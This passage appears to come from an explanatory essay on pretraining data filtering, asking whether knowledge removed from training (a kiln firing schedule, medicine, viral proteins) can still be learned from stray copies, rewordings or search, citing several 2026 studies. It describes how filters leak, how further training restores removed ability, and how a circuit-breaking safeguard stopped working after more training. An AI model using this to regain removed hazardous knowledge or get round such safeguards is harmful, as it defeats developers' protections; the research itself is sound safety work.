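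The experiment is also a poor guide to how much text a model needs to learn a single detail. A fact that appeared in only one document came up twice in training, well short of the ten or more appearances that Lu and Zhang's model needed. Many of the test questions may have depended on facts like that. A model could resist training on 305 million tokens of varied biology and still learn one firing schedule from a few hundred pages that all repeat it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training was not very large in absolute terms.

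In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some of their filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical tokens. A token filter could delete the schedule from the kiln article and keep the rest. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how much filtering slowed learning during pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach the models medicine afterwards.

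Rathi and Radford also found that when they randomly swapped some of the filter's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Evidently, a small amount of text that the filter misses can teach a model a lot about a broad subject. They warn that very large models might pick up a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip through.

A developer can add a second defence during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

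| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression reduced the models' general ability only slightly. It also made them worse at medical text and questions that weren't in the documents used for suppression, so it might counteract carriers that a filter had missed, although Glarou and Jaggi didn't plant any to test this.

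The billion-parameter filtered model caught up after about 1/3,000 as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. But it was tested on predicting medical prose, which depends heavily on vocabulary and style that a model can probably pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested question answering, which requires particular facts. A filtered model may therefore write fluently about a removed subject long before it learns the facts.

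Filtering has looked less durable in models of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size. Related proteins share patterns, so learning the missing ones may be more like relearning a style than learning an arbitrary firing temperature.

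### Gaps between copies

In concentrated training, one relevant text follows another. In pretraining, the model trains on a great deal of other text between two copies of the schedule, which can undo what it learned from the first. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the effect of such gaps by adding an artificial task to the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters. They kept the total number of examples the same but put one in every batch in one run and 100 in every hundredth batch in another.

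The models learned less when the gaps between examples were longer. In a simpler experiment, small models forgot nearly everything they had learned about a rare task before they saw the next examples, while larger models retained part of it and built on it. This is another reason to expect larger models to learn rarer things.

The gaps on the real web would be far longer. A hundred batches came to about 420 million tokens in the largest runs. If 50 copies of the schedule were spread evenly through 15 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 300 billion, or about 700 times as long. Nobody seems to have tested how much a large model retains over a gap that long.

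It also matters when the copies appear in training. *Hubble* found that the finished model had not memorized text inserted only in the first quarter of training. When the text was inserted only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of it than when the copies were spread throughout. Developers often save specialized or instructional text for the end, as O'Brien and colleagues did. That text could well include a polished model-written article on ceramics, which would then influence the model more than its share of the training text suggests.

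### Rewordings and short summaries

Model-written pages about the same glaze would mostly word the schedule differently, which could make the schedule easier to learn. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts when each fact had been repeated in the same two formats, and 46% when each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

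A follow-up experiment makes this result less relevant to carriers. Varying the training on later facts helped the model retain an early fact much better, but rewording the early fact itself made no clear difference. Rewording did help the model use a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions, rather than just restate it. Varied pages might likewise help a model apply the schedule to a different kiln without making the schedule harder to forget.

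O'Neill and colleagues also found that when a model could no longer answer any questions about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact. The effects of widely spaced copies of the schedule might therefore accumulate, even if no single copy is enough to teach it. However, these were small experiments in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

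Pretraining provides better evidence on rewording. When there were many copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Gu and colleagues added compressed versions of Wikipedia biographies, each little more than a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. The model learned up to 20 times as many facts, because each fact appeared more often in the same amount of text. A model might learn the firing schedule more efficiently from a chatbot's table of temperatures than from the potters' own pages. It would learn the schedule less efficiently from a long article that mentions it once.

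### Models that can look things up

A filtered model with a search tool may not need to learn the schedule, since it can find and read the potters' page. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on 1,000 biology questions when each prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts, but it stopped working after further training.

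Search also helps most with rare details, which models are least likely to recall from memory. If the potters' page is easy to find, a few hundred model-written copies of the schedule add little to what a model with a search tool can already do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may not add much either, because a person could use the search tool directly.

But stored knowledge matters when the source is hard to reach. The potters might take their page down, or a search engine might stop listing it. A model that had learned the schedule would still have it, even without an internet connection.

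Searching also requires some idea of what to look for. A potter whose glaze keeps coming out dull may not know that crystals need a long hold at a lower temperature, and so may never look it up. A model that has learned about the hold can suggest it without the potter asking about it. The open-book test didn't measure this difficulty because it always supplied the right abstract.

A developer also has less to monitor when a model has already learned a subject. Rathi and Radford expect a capable model that lacks knowledge of a subject to write out a lot of reasoning when working on it, which would make misuse easier to detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would offer much less protection if the model had already learned the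 same details from stray text on the web.
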